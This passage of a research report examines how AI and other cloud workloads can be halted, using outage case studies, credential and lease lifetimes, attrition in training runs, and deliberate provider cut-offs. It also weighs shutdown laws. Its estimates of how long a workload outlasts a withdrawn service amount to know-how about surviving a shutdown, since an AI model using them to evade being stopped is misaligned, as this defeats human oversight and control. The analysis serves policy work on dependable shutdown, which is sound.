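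Uber's audit also can't reveal dependencies inside a cloud provider. If Uber's own capacity runs short, it plans to rent tens of thousands of processor cores within an hour. Bansal and colleagues warn that providers cannot guarantee on-demand capacity at the scale Uber needs. A control-plane failure like AWS's in October 2025 could also block the request. A drill held while the provider's control plane was working would miss this dependency.

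Other companies have related systems. Bansal and colleagues mention a Google network design with a "Low-Dependency Requirement" and Meta's Defcon system, which switches off features within services during an overload.

### The strikes on AWS in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS's notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), describes structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Two of the UAE region's three zones were badly impaired. The third zone kept operating, but some services there had trouble because they depended on the damaged zones. The Record reports that roughly 60 AWS services in the area were disrupted.

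Unlike the software faults, the strikes stopped large numbers of running servers, so they are a test of whether losing a region's machines can halt a workload.

On March 3, the security company Whisper Security tested 30,910 customer domains on blocks of AWS addresses that had disappeared from the internet's routing system (*AWS Middle East Infrastructure Disruption*, 2026). About 54% responded, or about 47% excluding those that returned only error messages. Owners had moved 8,301 domains to new addresses, 91% of them still within AWS and most still in the UAE or Bahrain.

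Whisper Security also reports that 95% of about 250,000 EC2 server names did not answer web requests. That figure is weak evidence of how many servers had stopped, because many servers never answer such requests and the company gives no figure from before the strikes. The domain count may likewise include domains that were dead before the strikes.

Kong, a cloud customer that makes software for managing traffic between programs, lost its control plane in the region. According to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), its customers' proxies, the programs that handle the traffic, were unaffected, and all its other regions were healthy. By March 3 Kong had moved its services to a backup region in the Middle East. Two days later it found that a DNS record still pointed to the old region and was causing errors for some customers. The backup didn't last either, and on April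 2 Kong announced an indefinite outage in the Middle East and encouraged customers to move elsewhere.

The monitoring service PRTG had more trouble. Its *Services affected in me-central-1* (2026) records a move from the UAE to Bahrain, which then had problems too. PRTG next tried to move to Mumbai, which failed, and then succeeded in moving to Hyderabad. The cause of the Mumbai failure is unclear, though other customers may have been competing for capacity there.

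AWS said in September that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones, but that most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving data (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that data held only in Bahrain was also lost, because the damage there spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its regional services to withstand.

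Even the physical loss of machines in two regions did not reliably halt workloads, because owners with data elsewhere could restart them. But some customers who had no other copy of their data lost it permanently.

### Why Virginia reached further

The strikes seem to have had little effect on AWS regions elsewhere. Fortune (2026) described the disruption as localized and limited, unlike AWS's earlier software outages, and Haranas writes that the outage "wasn't global". But Christian (2026) refers to "widespread regional and global disruptions" in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Companies abroad could have lost services they ran in the Gulf, but AWS's notice named only the two damaged regions and recommended moving to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. AWS would probably not have recommended those regions if they had been failing too.

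The software fault in Virginia in October 2025 had almost the reverse effects. AWS reported that existing servers kept running, but some sign-ins and queries in other regions failed. This fits AWS's map of its global services, which places important control planes in Virginia and none in the UAE or Bahrain.

Virginia is also much larger. Doug Madory of the network analysis company Kentik told Fortune (2025) that it handles "orders of magnitude" more data than AWS's region in Ohio. A failure in Virginia would therefore affect more companies worldwide even if AWS kept no control planes there. The region's size probably explains much of the financial loss, though it wouldn't by itself explain the failed sign-ins in other regions.

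## Calculations of how long a workload outlasts a lost dependency

Nearly all the software outages described so far ended within a day, so they can't show what would happen if someone removed a shared service and left it off. Arithmetic can give rough answers, but the formula engineers usually start from assumes that a workload stops as soon as the shared service does, which is wrong for most running workloads.

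### The arithmetic of a shared part

Availability is the fraction of the time that a system works. Suppose a customer runs a copy of a workload in each of *n* regions. Each region works a fraction *r* of the time, the regions fail independently, and any one copy can carry the whole load. The chance that every region is down at once is (1 − r)^n. If all the copies also need one shared service, which works a fraction *g* of the time, the availability of the whole is

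g × (1 − (1 − r)^n)

In *Exponential Value at Linear Cost*, the AWS engineer Brooker (2023) gives this formula for several computers in one data center, but it works just as well for regions that share a service.

Take two regions that each work 99.9% of the time. Both are down together 0.1% × 0.1% of the time, which leaves 99.9999%, the same result as in a worked example in AWS's *Availability*. If the shared service works 99.95% of the time, the total falls to 99.9499%. In hours of downtime per year:

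| Regions | Regions alone | Regions plus a shared service at 99.95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours 46 minutes | 13 hours 8 minutes |
| 2 | 32 seconds | 4 hours 23 minutes 20 seconds |
| 3 | 0.03 seconds | 4 hours 22 minutes 48 seconds |

With the shared service, adding a second region reduces downtime by almost nine hours a year. A third reduces it by about another half a minute, and a fourth would make practically no difference, because the remaining downtime comes from the shared service itself.

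If the formula described real workloads, switching off the shared service would be an excellent way to halt one, because it would stop every copy, however many there were.

But the formula treats the shared service as what AWS calls a hard dependency, meaning that its interruption immediately interrupts whatever relies on it. A statically stable workload can continue for a while with what it already has, so the length of each outage matters more than the yearly total. A service has an availability of 99.95% whether it fails for one hour every 83 days or for 4 hours and 23 minutes once a year. A workload that can run for six hours without the service would get through either outage, and *g* would drop out of its formula.

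A provider could make a deliberate withdrawal last as long as it liked, so the useful number is how long the workload can manage.

### What has to run out

A running workload that loses a service stops only if it must keep renewing something from that service and the system fails closed when a renewal fails. In October 2025, for example, AWS's leases on its physical machines expired, but customers' servers kept running because an expired lease blocked only changes.

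A workload keeps running for as long as the issuer keeps renewing its credential, cached DNS answer or lease, plus the time remaining on the last one issued. If the workload needs several of these, it stops when the first one expires.

Programs on AWS servers often use credentials that last six hours, according to *Avoid extending IMDS credentials expiry unconditionally*, ysaito1001's note on a change to an AWS software library. AWS makes new credentials available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, so if the issuer stopped without warning, a server would have between five minutes and six hours left, or about three hours on average. If 100 servers renewed at evenly spread times, they would lose access one by one, roughly every three and a half minutes, with the last losing it after almost six hours.

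These times could be slightly too short. AWS wrote its library so that a failed renewal never prevents a program from using the credentials it already has. If the only credentials available have expired, the library keeps using them and tries to get new ones 10 to 15 minutes later. The service receiving them may still reject them, but AWS presumably wouldn't have written this code if its services always rejected expired credentials.

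### A workload in Frankfurt without Virginia

If a workload in Frankfurt loses contact with Northern Virginia, where IAM's control plane is, nothing starts to run out immediately. Frankfurt issues its own temporary credentials, and AWS promises that a region can do this independently for at least 24 hours.

The table assumes that Frankfurt stops issuing credentials at exactly 24 hours, which is pessimistic for the workload. It also assumes that AWS's promise covers the credentials AWS gives to servers, which the promise doesn't mention separately. The last column shows what would happen if the credential issuer or the DNS servers in Frankfurt stopped immediately. The lifetimes for role sessions, in which a program temporarily takes on a set of permissions, come from AWS's comparison of credentials and a post on AWS's security blog.

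| What the workload relies on | Lifetime | Loses access after losing Virginia | Loses access if Frankfurt's own service stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term access key | Unlimited | Never | Never, since there is nothing to renew |
| Role session, default length | 1 hour | 24 to 25 hours | Within 1 hour |
| Role session, longest | 12 hours | 24 to 36 hours | Within 12 hours |
| Server credentials | 6 hours | 24 to 30 hours | 5 minutes to 6 hours |
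| Cached DNS answers | Usually minutes | Never, since DNS servers keep answering | Usually minutes |
| Only its own disk and processor | Nothing to renew | Never | Never |

AWS also issues session tokens that last up to 36 hours, which would extend the total to 60 hours. But it issues them only to users with a permanent identity, and if such a user has a long-term key, that key would keep working anyway.

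If the link to Virginia were cut, the workload would therefore keep its access for at least a day, and possibly indefinitely. Even after losing access, a program that had already loaded its data could keep computing.

### Attrition in a training run

A freeze could also stop a workload by attrition, as machines fail and nobody can replace them. How long this takes depends mostly on whether the work needs all its machines at once.

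In training a large AI model, thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, usually work in lockstep and combine their results after every step. If one fails, they all stop and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's progress.

In 2024 Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is about 3.8 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Newer figures are similar after adjusting for cluster size. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 for a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a 63-server cluster in South Korea that had 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 a day per 1,000 servers.

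Failures come faster in the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, whereas scaling up their rate for the smaller run would predict one every 50 minutes. Network link failures alone could account for much of this. *MCCL* (2026) points out that even if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links would have its first link failure in under half an hour.

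The effect of a freeze on such a run depends on how the run restarts. In the simplest method that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the job returns all its GPUs to Meta's private cloud after a failure and requests a new set. If the cloud could not allocate machines, the run would end at its first interruption, even if the cause was a software bug and every machine was healthy. At Llama 3's rate of interruptions, this would happen within about three hours.

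A run that keeps its machines would last longer. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large runs. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting fixed 73% of failures. So the run might lose a machine in between 27% and 77% of interruptions. The 77% figure is close to the 78% of Llama 3's interruptions that *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes to hardware, but it is probably too high, because some broken machines need only a reset and ByteDance fixed another 9.2% of its failures by undoing code changes.

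At Llama 3's failure rate, the run would lose two to six machines a day. With no spares, it would stop after 4 to 12 hours on average.

Large runs keep spare machines. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 working servers. ByteDance estimates how often each machine fails in a day and keeps enough standbys to cover 99% of cases. If a run lost machines at Llama 3's rate, ByteDance's rule, applied to a day's losses, would give it 6 to 12 spares, which would last two to three days.

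AWS's two long freezes, of about 7 and 14 hours, were shorter than that. A run like Llama 3 would have had two interruptions during the 7-hour freeze and four or five during the 14-hour one, so a handful of spares would have been enough.

These estimates also assume that the run can't shrink. Meta has since designed a training system that lets a run continue on fewer GPUs by dividing it into 10 to 20 replicas, each of which trains on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops. Meta built the system because a full restart at 100,000 GPUs takes about 10 of the 18 minutes between failures, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. The new design raises that to 80%. If Llama 3's operators could have used a tenth of their servers as spares, the run could have lasted one to three months in a freeze, at a somewhat lower speed.

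Attrition might stop a run without producing a halt, since a halted workload does not restart by itself. In Lablup's cluster, software retried failed runs automatically, typically after 11 minutes. A run that stopped for lack of machines could restart automatically from its last checkpoint soon after the freeze ended.

### Attrition in a serving fleet

A serving fleet answers users' requests. Its machines, or small groups of them, work separately, so if one fails, the others take over its share.

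Suppose a fleet has 300 servers and needs 200 at its busiest, the same 50% spare capacity that AWS uses in its own three-zone services. If the fleet loses three servers a month and can't replace them, it will still have just enough for its busiest times after 33 months. AI servers may fail more often. At the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU run, the spare capacity would last almost five months even if every interruption permanently removed a server. After that, users would see slow answers and errors at busy times, but the fleet would keep working.

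A freeze therefore threatens training far more than serving, which makes it poorly suited to many emergencies. The incidents that have led people to ask for ways of stopping AI, such as the compromise of Hugging Face in July 2026, involved models that were already trained and in use.

### OpenAI's outage of December 11, 2024

A lost control plane can stop a service much faster if running work depends on it in a way the owner overlooked. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes an outage in which this took down all the company's services.

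OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters around the world, managed with the container system Kubernetes. Each cluster has its own control plane, and the data plane was meant to run largely without it. *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) notes that Kubernetes normally behaves this way. But OpenAI's programs found one another through DNS, which depended on the control plane.

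On December 11, OpenAI installed new monitoring software on its clusters. The software made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to process in larger clusters. In the largest clusters, thousands of machines sent these requests at once and overwhelmed the control plane. OpenAI had tested the software the day before, but on a cluster too small to show the problem.

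DNS caching then hid the failure. Each machine kept copies of recent DNS answers, so programs could still find one another at the old addresses. The copies expired over about 20 minutes, and the installation continued in the meantime:

- 2:51 PM Pacific time: the installation began.
- 3:13 PM: alerts warned engineers.
- 3:16 PM: engineers identified the cause, and the first customers noticed problems.
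- 3:20 PM: the installation reached the last cluster.
- 3:40 PM: the effect on customers peaked.
- 4:36 PM: the first cluster recovered.
- 7:38 PM: the last cluster recovered.

Engineers knew the cause almost as soon as customers were affected, and they only had to remove the new software to fix it. But removing it required the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. Once their DNS copies expired, machines had to look up every address again, which put still more load on the control plane.

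The engineers shrank the clusters to reduce the number of requests, and at the same time blocked network access to the control plane's administrative interface so that the control plane could catch up, and gave it more servers. Eventually they regained enough control to delete the software. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after they found the cause.

Losing control planes stopped OpenAI's products worldwide in under an hour. OpenAI's account is detailed and embarrassing enough to be believable, but it describes programs that could not reach one another, not machines that shut down. The stoppage also depended on a weakness that OpenAI then promised to remove. The company planned to separate the data plane from the control plane and test whether services could survive longer without the control plane. It also promised emergency access to the control plane, which would help anyone who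 had to stop a workload by sending it commands.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some of OpenAI's clusters still had problems after engineers regained control, because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time and used up the available capacity. Engineers had to intervene again.

In a metastable failure, a temporary problem pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the problem ends. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a simulated server whose queue was still full 600 seconds after the load returned to normal.

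*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small simulation to explain the most common kind, the retry storm. A server can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. If a request gets no answer within four steps, it is sent again. The server has enough spare capacity to clear the backlog after a short surge, but after a longer one, requests wait in the queue for more than four steps, so each arrives at least twice. The server then receives at least 60 requests per step, although users are again making only 30. It spends much of its time on repeats of requests it has already answered, so the queue keeps growing.

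Farahbakhsh and colleagues write that only drastic steps, such as restarting the system or cutting off communication, have ended such a failure in reported incidents. AWS's congestive collapse in October 2025 ended similarly.

When the provider ends a halt by switching the withdrawn service back on, every program that has been waiting for it will try to use it at once. Suppose a million servers renew six-hour credentials at evenly spread times, so that the issuer normally handles about 46 renewals a second. If the issuer has been off long enough for all the credentials to expire, and each server tries again once a minute, it will receive almost 17,000 requests a second when it returns, 360 times the normal load. A withdrawal would have to be long to affect a well-prepared workload, and a long withdrawal makes this rush worse.

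Providers can reduce the danger by bringing a service back gradually. Senders can also wait longer after each failed attempt, which prevents the retry storm in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' simulation. Having the server answer original requests before repeats also works, and avoids the extra waiting. But many of the programs that retry belong to customers, so a provider can't be sure how they will behave. Even AWS's own programs didn't wait long enough in December 2021.

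A halt by instruction should be easier to undo. If a provider lifts a block on one customer, only that customer's programs come back.

### Withdrawal removes the means of instruction

OpenAI's engineers knew what to delete but could not delete it without the control plane. Anyone who deliberately withdraws a control plane would create the same problem for themselves.

If a provider tries to stop the workload in Frankfurt by cutting the region off from IAM's control plane in Virginia, it loses a much faster way to remove the workload's access. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that an administrator can attach a rule to a role, denying everything to sessions that began before a certain time. AWS sets that time about 30 seconds ahead, to allow for the delay in copying the rule to each region. Revoking access should therefore take about half a minute, compared with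 24 hours or more for withdrawal. But the rule is a change to IAM, so it has to go through Virginia and would not reach Frankfurt once the link was cut.

Revocation does not affect long-term keys or sessions started afterwards, so an administrator also has to stop the role from issuing new sessions. Revocation also removes access without stopping the server. To stop the server, someone has to send a shutdown order through EC2's control plane in Frankfurt, which should still work when Virginia is out of reach. If the provider has withdrawn that control plane as well, the order cannot be delivered.

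The provider could use both methods if it gave its orders before cutting the link. The servers would already be off when the link was cut, and Frankfurt would keep applying the new rules it had received. Cutting the link would then add little except to block further changes, including a correction if the provider had stopped the wrong customer.

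## Deliberate cut-offs by providers and the power to order them

A cloud account normally covers every region its owner uses, so a provider can suspend it without breaking anything other customers share or looking for servers region by region. Providers routinely suspend customers who don't pay or who send spam, but they rarely publish what happened to the machines. The most detailed public record comes from a case in which Google suspended a customer by mistake.

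### Google's mistaken suspension of Railway

Railway hosts software for other companies, on servers it rents from Google and AWS and on machines of its own. On May 19, 2026, an automated action at Google put Railway's main account into a suspended status, along with many other accounts and without warning. As Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, describe it from Railway's side, everything Railway hosted on Google's servers went offline immediately. (Their times don't quite fit together. Railway's first alarm came at 22:10 UTC, ten minutes before the time they give for the suspension.)

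Google restored access to the account nine minutes after that stated time, but the servers stayed off and their disks inaccessible. The first disk came back after about 50 minutes, and servers began to recover after a little over three hours. The outage lasted about eight hours. It stopped the servers outright, and none of the software outages at AWS, Google or Microsoft affected customers' running servers as severely.

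The suspension halted only the workloads Railway ran on Google's cloud. Those on AWS and on Railway's own machines kept running, but visitors soon couldn't reach them because the systems that direct traffic got their routes from a control plane at Google. Copies of the routes began to expire 15 minutes after the suspension, and eventually every Railway workload in every region was unreachable. Railway had built this hidden dependency itself and is now removing it, so a second suspension would probably disrupt less.

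Even though only one customer's programs were coming back, Railway sent so many repeated requests to GitHub, the code-hosting site, that GitHub began limiting them, which temporarily blocked some logins and software builds.

### How far the UniSuper deletion reached

In May 2024 UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, lost a private cloud, a set of machines that Google ran for it alone. In a statement with Google on May 8, UniSuper (2024) said that it had kept duplicates in two geographies and that a deletion had removed both. If so, this would be a rare public case of one instruction destroying a workload in two regions.

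Google Cloud's later review, *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), instead describes the loss of one private cloud that covered two zones of a single region. Google has an interest in making the accident look small, but its review is more specific than the first statement, and UniSuper's page now refers readers to it. The case is therefore good evidence that a deletion can defeat redundancy between zones, but poor evidence that it can do so between regions.

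In early 2023, Google's staff left one parameter blank when they set up UniSuper's private cloud with an internal tool, so the system gave the cloud a fixed term of one year and deleted it when the year ended. UniSuper got no notice because Google sends notices only before deletions that customers request.

UniSuper's other private clouds survived, as did its Google account and its backups in Google's file storage in the same region. It also had backups with another provider, but recovery still took several days of round-the-clock work. Deletion is a poor way to halt anything someone may want back, because undoing it depends on copies the provider may not control.

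### AWS and Parler

Parler was a social network that claimed 15 million accounts. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend all services at 11:59 PM on January 10 because Parler wasn't removing posts that encouraged violence. AWS did so that night and Parler went offline, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021).

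The court's order does not list regions or describe what happened to the servers. But Parler told the court it could not function online at all, so no copy elsewhere can have taken over. Parler sued the next morning. On January 21, the judge refused to make AWS restore the service while the case continued. Parler came back online in mid-February with another host.

AWS needed no new legal power or technical preparation to cut off Parler. Parler was also easy to target because it was a known customer with a known account.

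### Narrower cut-offs by Microsoft

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, is majority-owned by Russian companies, and the European Union sanctioned it on July 18, 2025. According to Rediff (2025), Microsoft cut off Nayara's services on Monday, July 28, and restored them at 10 AM that Wednesday, just before a hearing in the Delhi High Court. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and to software it had paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It did not complain about its refining machinery.

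No government is known to have told Microsoft to suspend Nayara's service. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reports that Nayara accused Microsoft of acting solely on a "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying that it was still talking to the EU about keeping the service going. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara had meanwhile turned to an Indian email provider, so it could still communicate without Microsoft's email.

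Microsoft made a more selective cut-off in September 2025. Its president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. He was responding to reports in *The Guardian* that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

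Microsoft gave no list of regions. Months later, the digital rights group EFF (2026) complained that the company still hadn't explained exactly which services it had suspended. There is no public sign that Microsoft reversed the decision.

### When the AI company runs the workload

In all of these cases a provider acted against somebody else's workload. An AI company that serves its own model, by contrast, knows which servers run the model, and every request passes through its own systems, so it can refuse requests without shutting down a machine or identifying a cloud account.

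Anthropic cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, under a US Commerce Department order against foreign access to the two models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company disabled both for everyone late that Friday, while its less powerful models stayed available. Access through AWS also ended immediately, according to PYMNTS's *EU Digital Sovereignty Debate Intensifies Over CAIDA’s Scope* (2026). An order to the models' developer therefore also cut off customers who used them through another company's cloud.

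As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic also did not have to destroy or permanently stop anything. The department dropped its licence requirement on June 30, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

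This worked because Anthropic cooperated. If an AI company refused to stop its model, or had lost control of it, a government would have to turn to the owner of the machines. If the company rented its servers, the owner would be a cloud provider, and the order would look like the one that affected Railway. Google and Microsoft both develop AI models and run clouds, so for some workloads the government would have no separate company to turn to.

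Of the cases in this table, only Railway's comes with a public timeline of servers stopping and starting again.

| Case | Who decided | What the order acted on | How soon | What it stopped | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, 2021 | AWS | Whole account | The night after notice | The whole service | None; a judge declined to order it |
| UniSuper, 2024 | Google's software, after a staff error | One private cloud | A year after the error | Every machine in that private cloud, in one region | Rebuilt over several days |
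| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft, because of EU sanctions | The company's Microsoft services | Ten days after the sanctions | Email, meetings, access to data | After about two days |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Selected subscriptions | About seven weeks after the first press report | Some storage and AI services | None known |
| Railway, 2026 | Google's automation, by mistake | Whole account | Minutes | All servers at Google; routes to the rest | Access in 9 minutes, service in about 8 hours |
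| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended it to everyone | Access to two models | The same day | Customers' requests | After less than three weeks |

### What an order requires

To cut off a workload, a provider first has to know which accounts run it. That was simple with Parler but hard with the Israeli unit. Smith writes that Microsoft, on principle, did not look at the customer's content and relied on its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. *The Guardian* had sources with information that Microsoft could not access.

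Microsoft's review took time, and its order came about seven weeks after the first article. According to *Guardian* reporting excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of that article, and planned to put them on AWS. The order may therefore have stopped very little of the work that had prompted it.

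Providers can also infer who a customer is from its behavior. Leiphone's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, an exclusive from September 2026, describes a wave of account closures over the use of Claude by customers of AWS's and Microsoft's businesses in China. It reports that accounts in Singapore were exposed by a Sunday that was a working day in China to make up for a holiday, presumably because their users were unusually busy that day. But a Singaporean company with a deadline could produce the same pattern.

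A large training run should be much easier for a provider to find than a small copy of a trained model on a few rented servers, which looks like any other program. The training run occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks, usually under a negotiated contract, and the provider's sales staff will know the customer by name.

A deliberate cut-off also requires the provider's own controls to work. Google's systems were healthy when it suspended Railway, but the same suspension might have stalled during Google's outage of June 2025.

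Someone then has to be available to order the cut-off and, just as importantly, to reverse it. AWS could choose when to cut off Parler, but Anthropic had to act on a Friday evening. Google's automation suspended Railway without anyone giving the order, but Railway needed Google staff to help repair the damage. Railway claims they took nearly an hour to engage, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details*. InfoQ (2026) noted soon afterwards that Google had not explained the suspension publicly. Without staff available, an automatic halt would stop a workload quickly but be slow to reverse.

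### Power under contract

A provider's quickest legal route to cutting off a customer is the contract the customer has already accepted. Parler argued that AWS had to give it 30 days to correct any breach. The court found that the contract also let AWS terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS could suspend any customer that was in breach, and Parler had not denied that some posts broke AWS's rules.

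The preliminary ruling did not settle Parler's claims, but it suggests that a customer who has broken the rules will struggle to get a fast court order against a suspension. Microsoft restored Nayara's service within days of being sued and before the hearing, so no judge had to decide whether that suspension was lawful.

Contracts are a much weaker safety measure because they allow a provider to cut off a customer but don't require it to. AWS could have kept hosting Parler. A provider that earned much of its revenue from one AI company might hesitate to cut that company off on suspicion, and could be sued if the suspicion proved wrong.

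### Power under sanctions and export controls

Sanctions remove that choice. When the US Treasury lists a person or organization, US companies generally may not deal with them without an exemption, and violators face civil or criminal penalties (JURIST, *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties*, 2026). For a US cloud provider, a listing amounts to an order to stop serving that customer in every region.

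Autistici/Inventati was an Italian collective that had hosted email and websites for activists since 2001. The United States gave it a terrorist designation on August 26, 2026, alleging that it provided services to violent anti-fascist groups, which the collective disputed. The Next Web's *Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati is shutting down after a US terrorist designation* reports that PayPal suspended the collective's account on August 27 and that Public Interest Registry, which runs the .org registry, disabled its main domain name on August 28. Its Italian bank suspended its account on September 1. On September 6, the collective announced that it would close, ending about 16,000 mailboxes and 10,000 blogs.

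No court took part, and everyone acted sooner than they had to. On the day of the listing, the US Treasury's sanctions office issued a licence for companies to wind down their dealings (OFAC, *Counter Terrorism Designations; Issuance of Counter Terrorism General License*, 2026). *Authorizing the Wind Down of Transactions Involving Autistici Inventati* (OFAC, 2026) ends that period on September 25. The Italian interior ministry said it had no duty to enforce US sanctions. But according to Whittaker (2026), in *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions*, foreign companies that deal with a listed group can be sanctioned themselves, and the bank said that refusing would have endangered its survival.

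The .org registry, a global service one level above any cloud, keeps the master list of names ending in .org. When it disables a name, lookups eventually fail everywhere, whichever provider or region hosts the servers. The collective's servers, which were in the Netherlands, kept running after its name was disabled. The collective chose to close because it feared legal and financial trouble for the people around it. Losing the name would not have affected a program that doesn't need visitors, though an unpaid electricity bill might have stopped it some weeks later.

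Sanctions also require a named target. They can cut off a known company in every US-run region, but they are of little use against a rogue program whose operator is unknown.

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic as an escalation in the use of these controls against AI models. Export controls work fast but are poorly suited to an emergency, because the order as written would have allowed Americans to keep running a dangerous model for other Americans.

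Governments can also simply ask providers to restrict access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, around the same time, OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Laws written to stop AI

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered clouds directly, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy under their control. It would also have required companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train one of the largest models.

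Developers could have met SB 1047's shutdown duty either region by region or with one switch for a whole account. The bill would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a requirement few other proposals include. A shutdown could not have reached copies of a model that other people had downloaded.

SB 53, which California adopted instead in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it contains no shutdown duty. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict it or withdraw it from the market, but such an order does not oblige a cloud provider to stop a server. The US Congress had not enacted the proposed AI Kill Switch Act by October 2026.

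*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four jobs for cloud providers in AI regulation: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by limiting access. Providers are well suited to these jobs because a few companies own much of the hardware and already meter how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. It would have required US cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models, and it would have allowed the department to restrict certain foreign accounts.

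The cut-offs above suggest that stopping a customer's workload is easier than finding out what the customer is doing. Google accidentally stopped a large customer's servers in minutes. Microsoft had trouble establishing what one customer was doing, even with a motivated review team and weeks of press coverage.

### Who should hold the switch

People who want a dependable way to stop a workload argue that when its owner won't stop it or has lost control, the provider is often the only party that can reach every copy. If no one has settled in advance who may give the order, the program will keep running while lawyers check the contracts. Providers also already have such switches and use them under their own terms, with little outside review, so rejecting a dependable stop would not remove that power.

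Their opponents can cite almost every case in the table. The Railway suspension was an error, and so was UniSuper's deletion, even though the provider had strong reasons to avoid it. A legal duty to act quickly would probably cause more such mistakes, because a provider that faces penalties for delay will suspend first and investigate later, as the companies around Autistici did.

Critics worry more about abuse of this power than about error. Whittaker describes what happened to Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, after the US government sanctioned her in 2025 over her part in an investigation of US troops in Afghanistan. Her Amazon account closed, her credit card failed and her Microsoft-hosted email would not load. The Italian chapter of the Internet Society, the nonprofit that owns the .org registry, accepted that the registry, Public Interest Registry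 (PIR), had to obey US orders. But its *Disabling of the autistici.org domain name by PIR* (2026) argues that no single government should decide who keeps a .org name anywhere in the world, and suggests moving the registry to another jurisdiction.

A power to halt AI workloads would be based on safety rather than foreign policy, and a good law could limit it to safety. The sanctions cases are still relevant because the US government used sanctions, an old and legitimate tool, against targets that few people had in mind when they accepted its use.

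### Europe and the American "kill switch"

Fear of deliberate cut-offs is strongest in Europe, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than 70% of the cloud market. It grew in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked the email account of Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, after the US sanctioned him. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped its services to the court. But a Microsoft spokesperson had earlier described a process that led to "excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services", according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

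The two statements are compatible, because Microsoft kept serving the court as an organization while one person lost an account. JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions* (2026) notes that Khan moved to a Swiss email provider. Neither Smith nor the court would explain exactly how it happened. The halt was very narrowly targeted, but that did not reassure the people who might be next.

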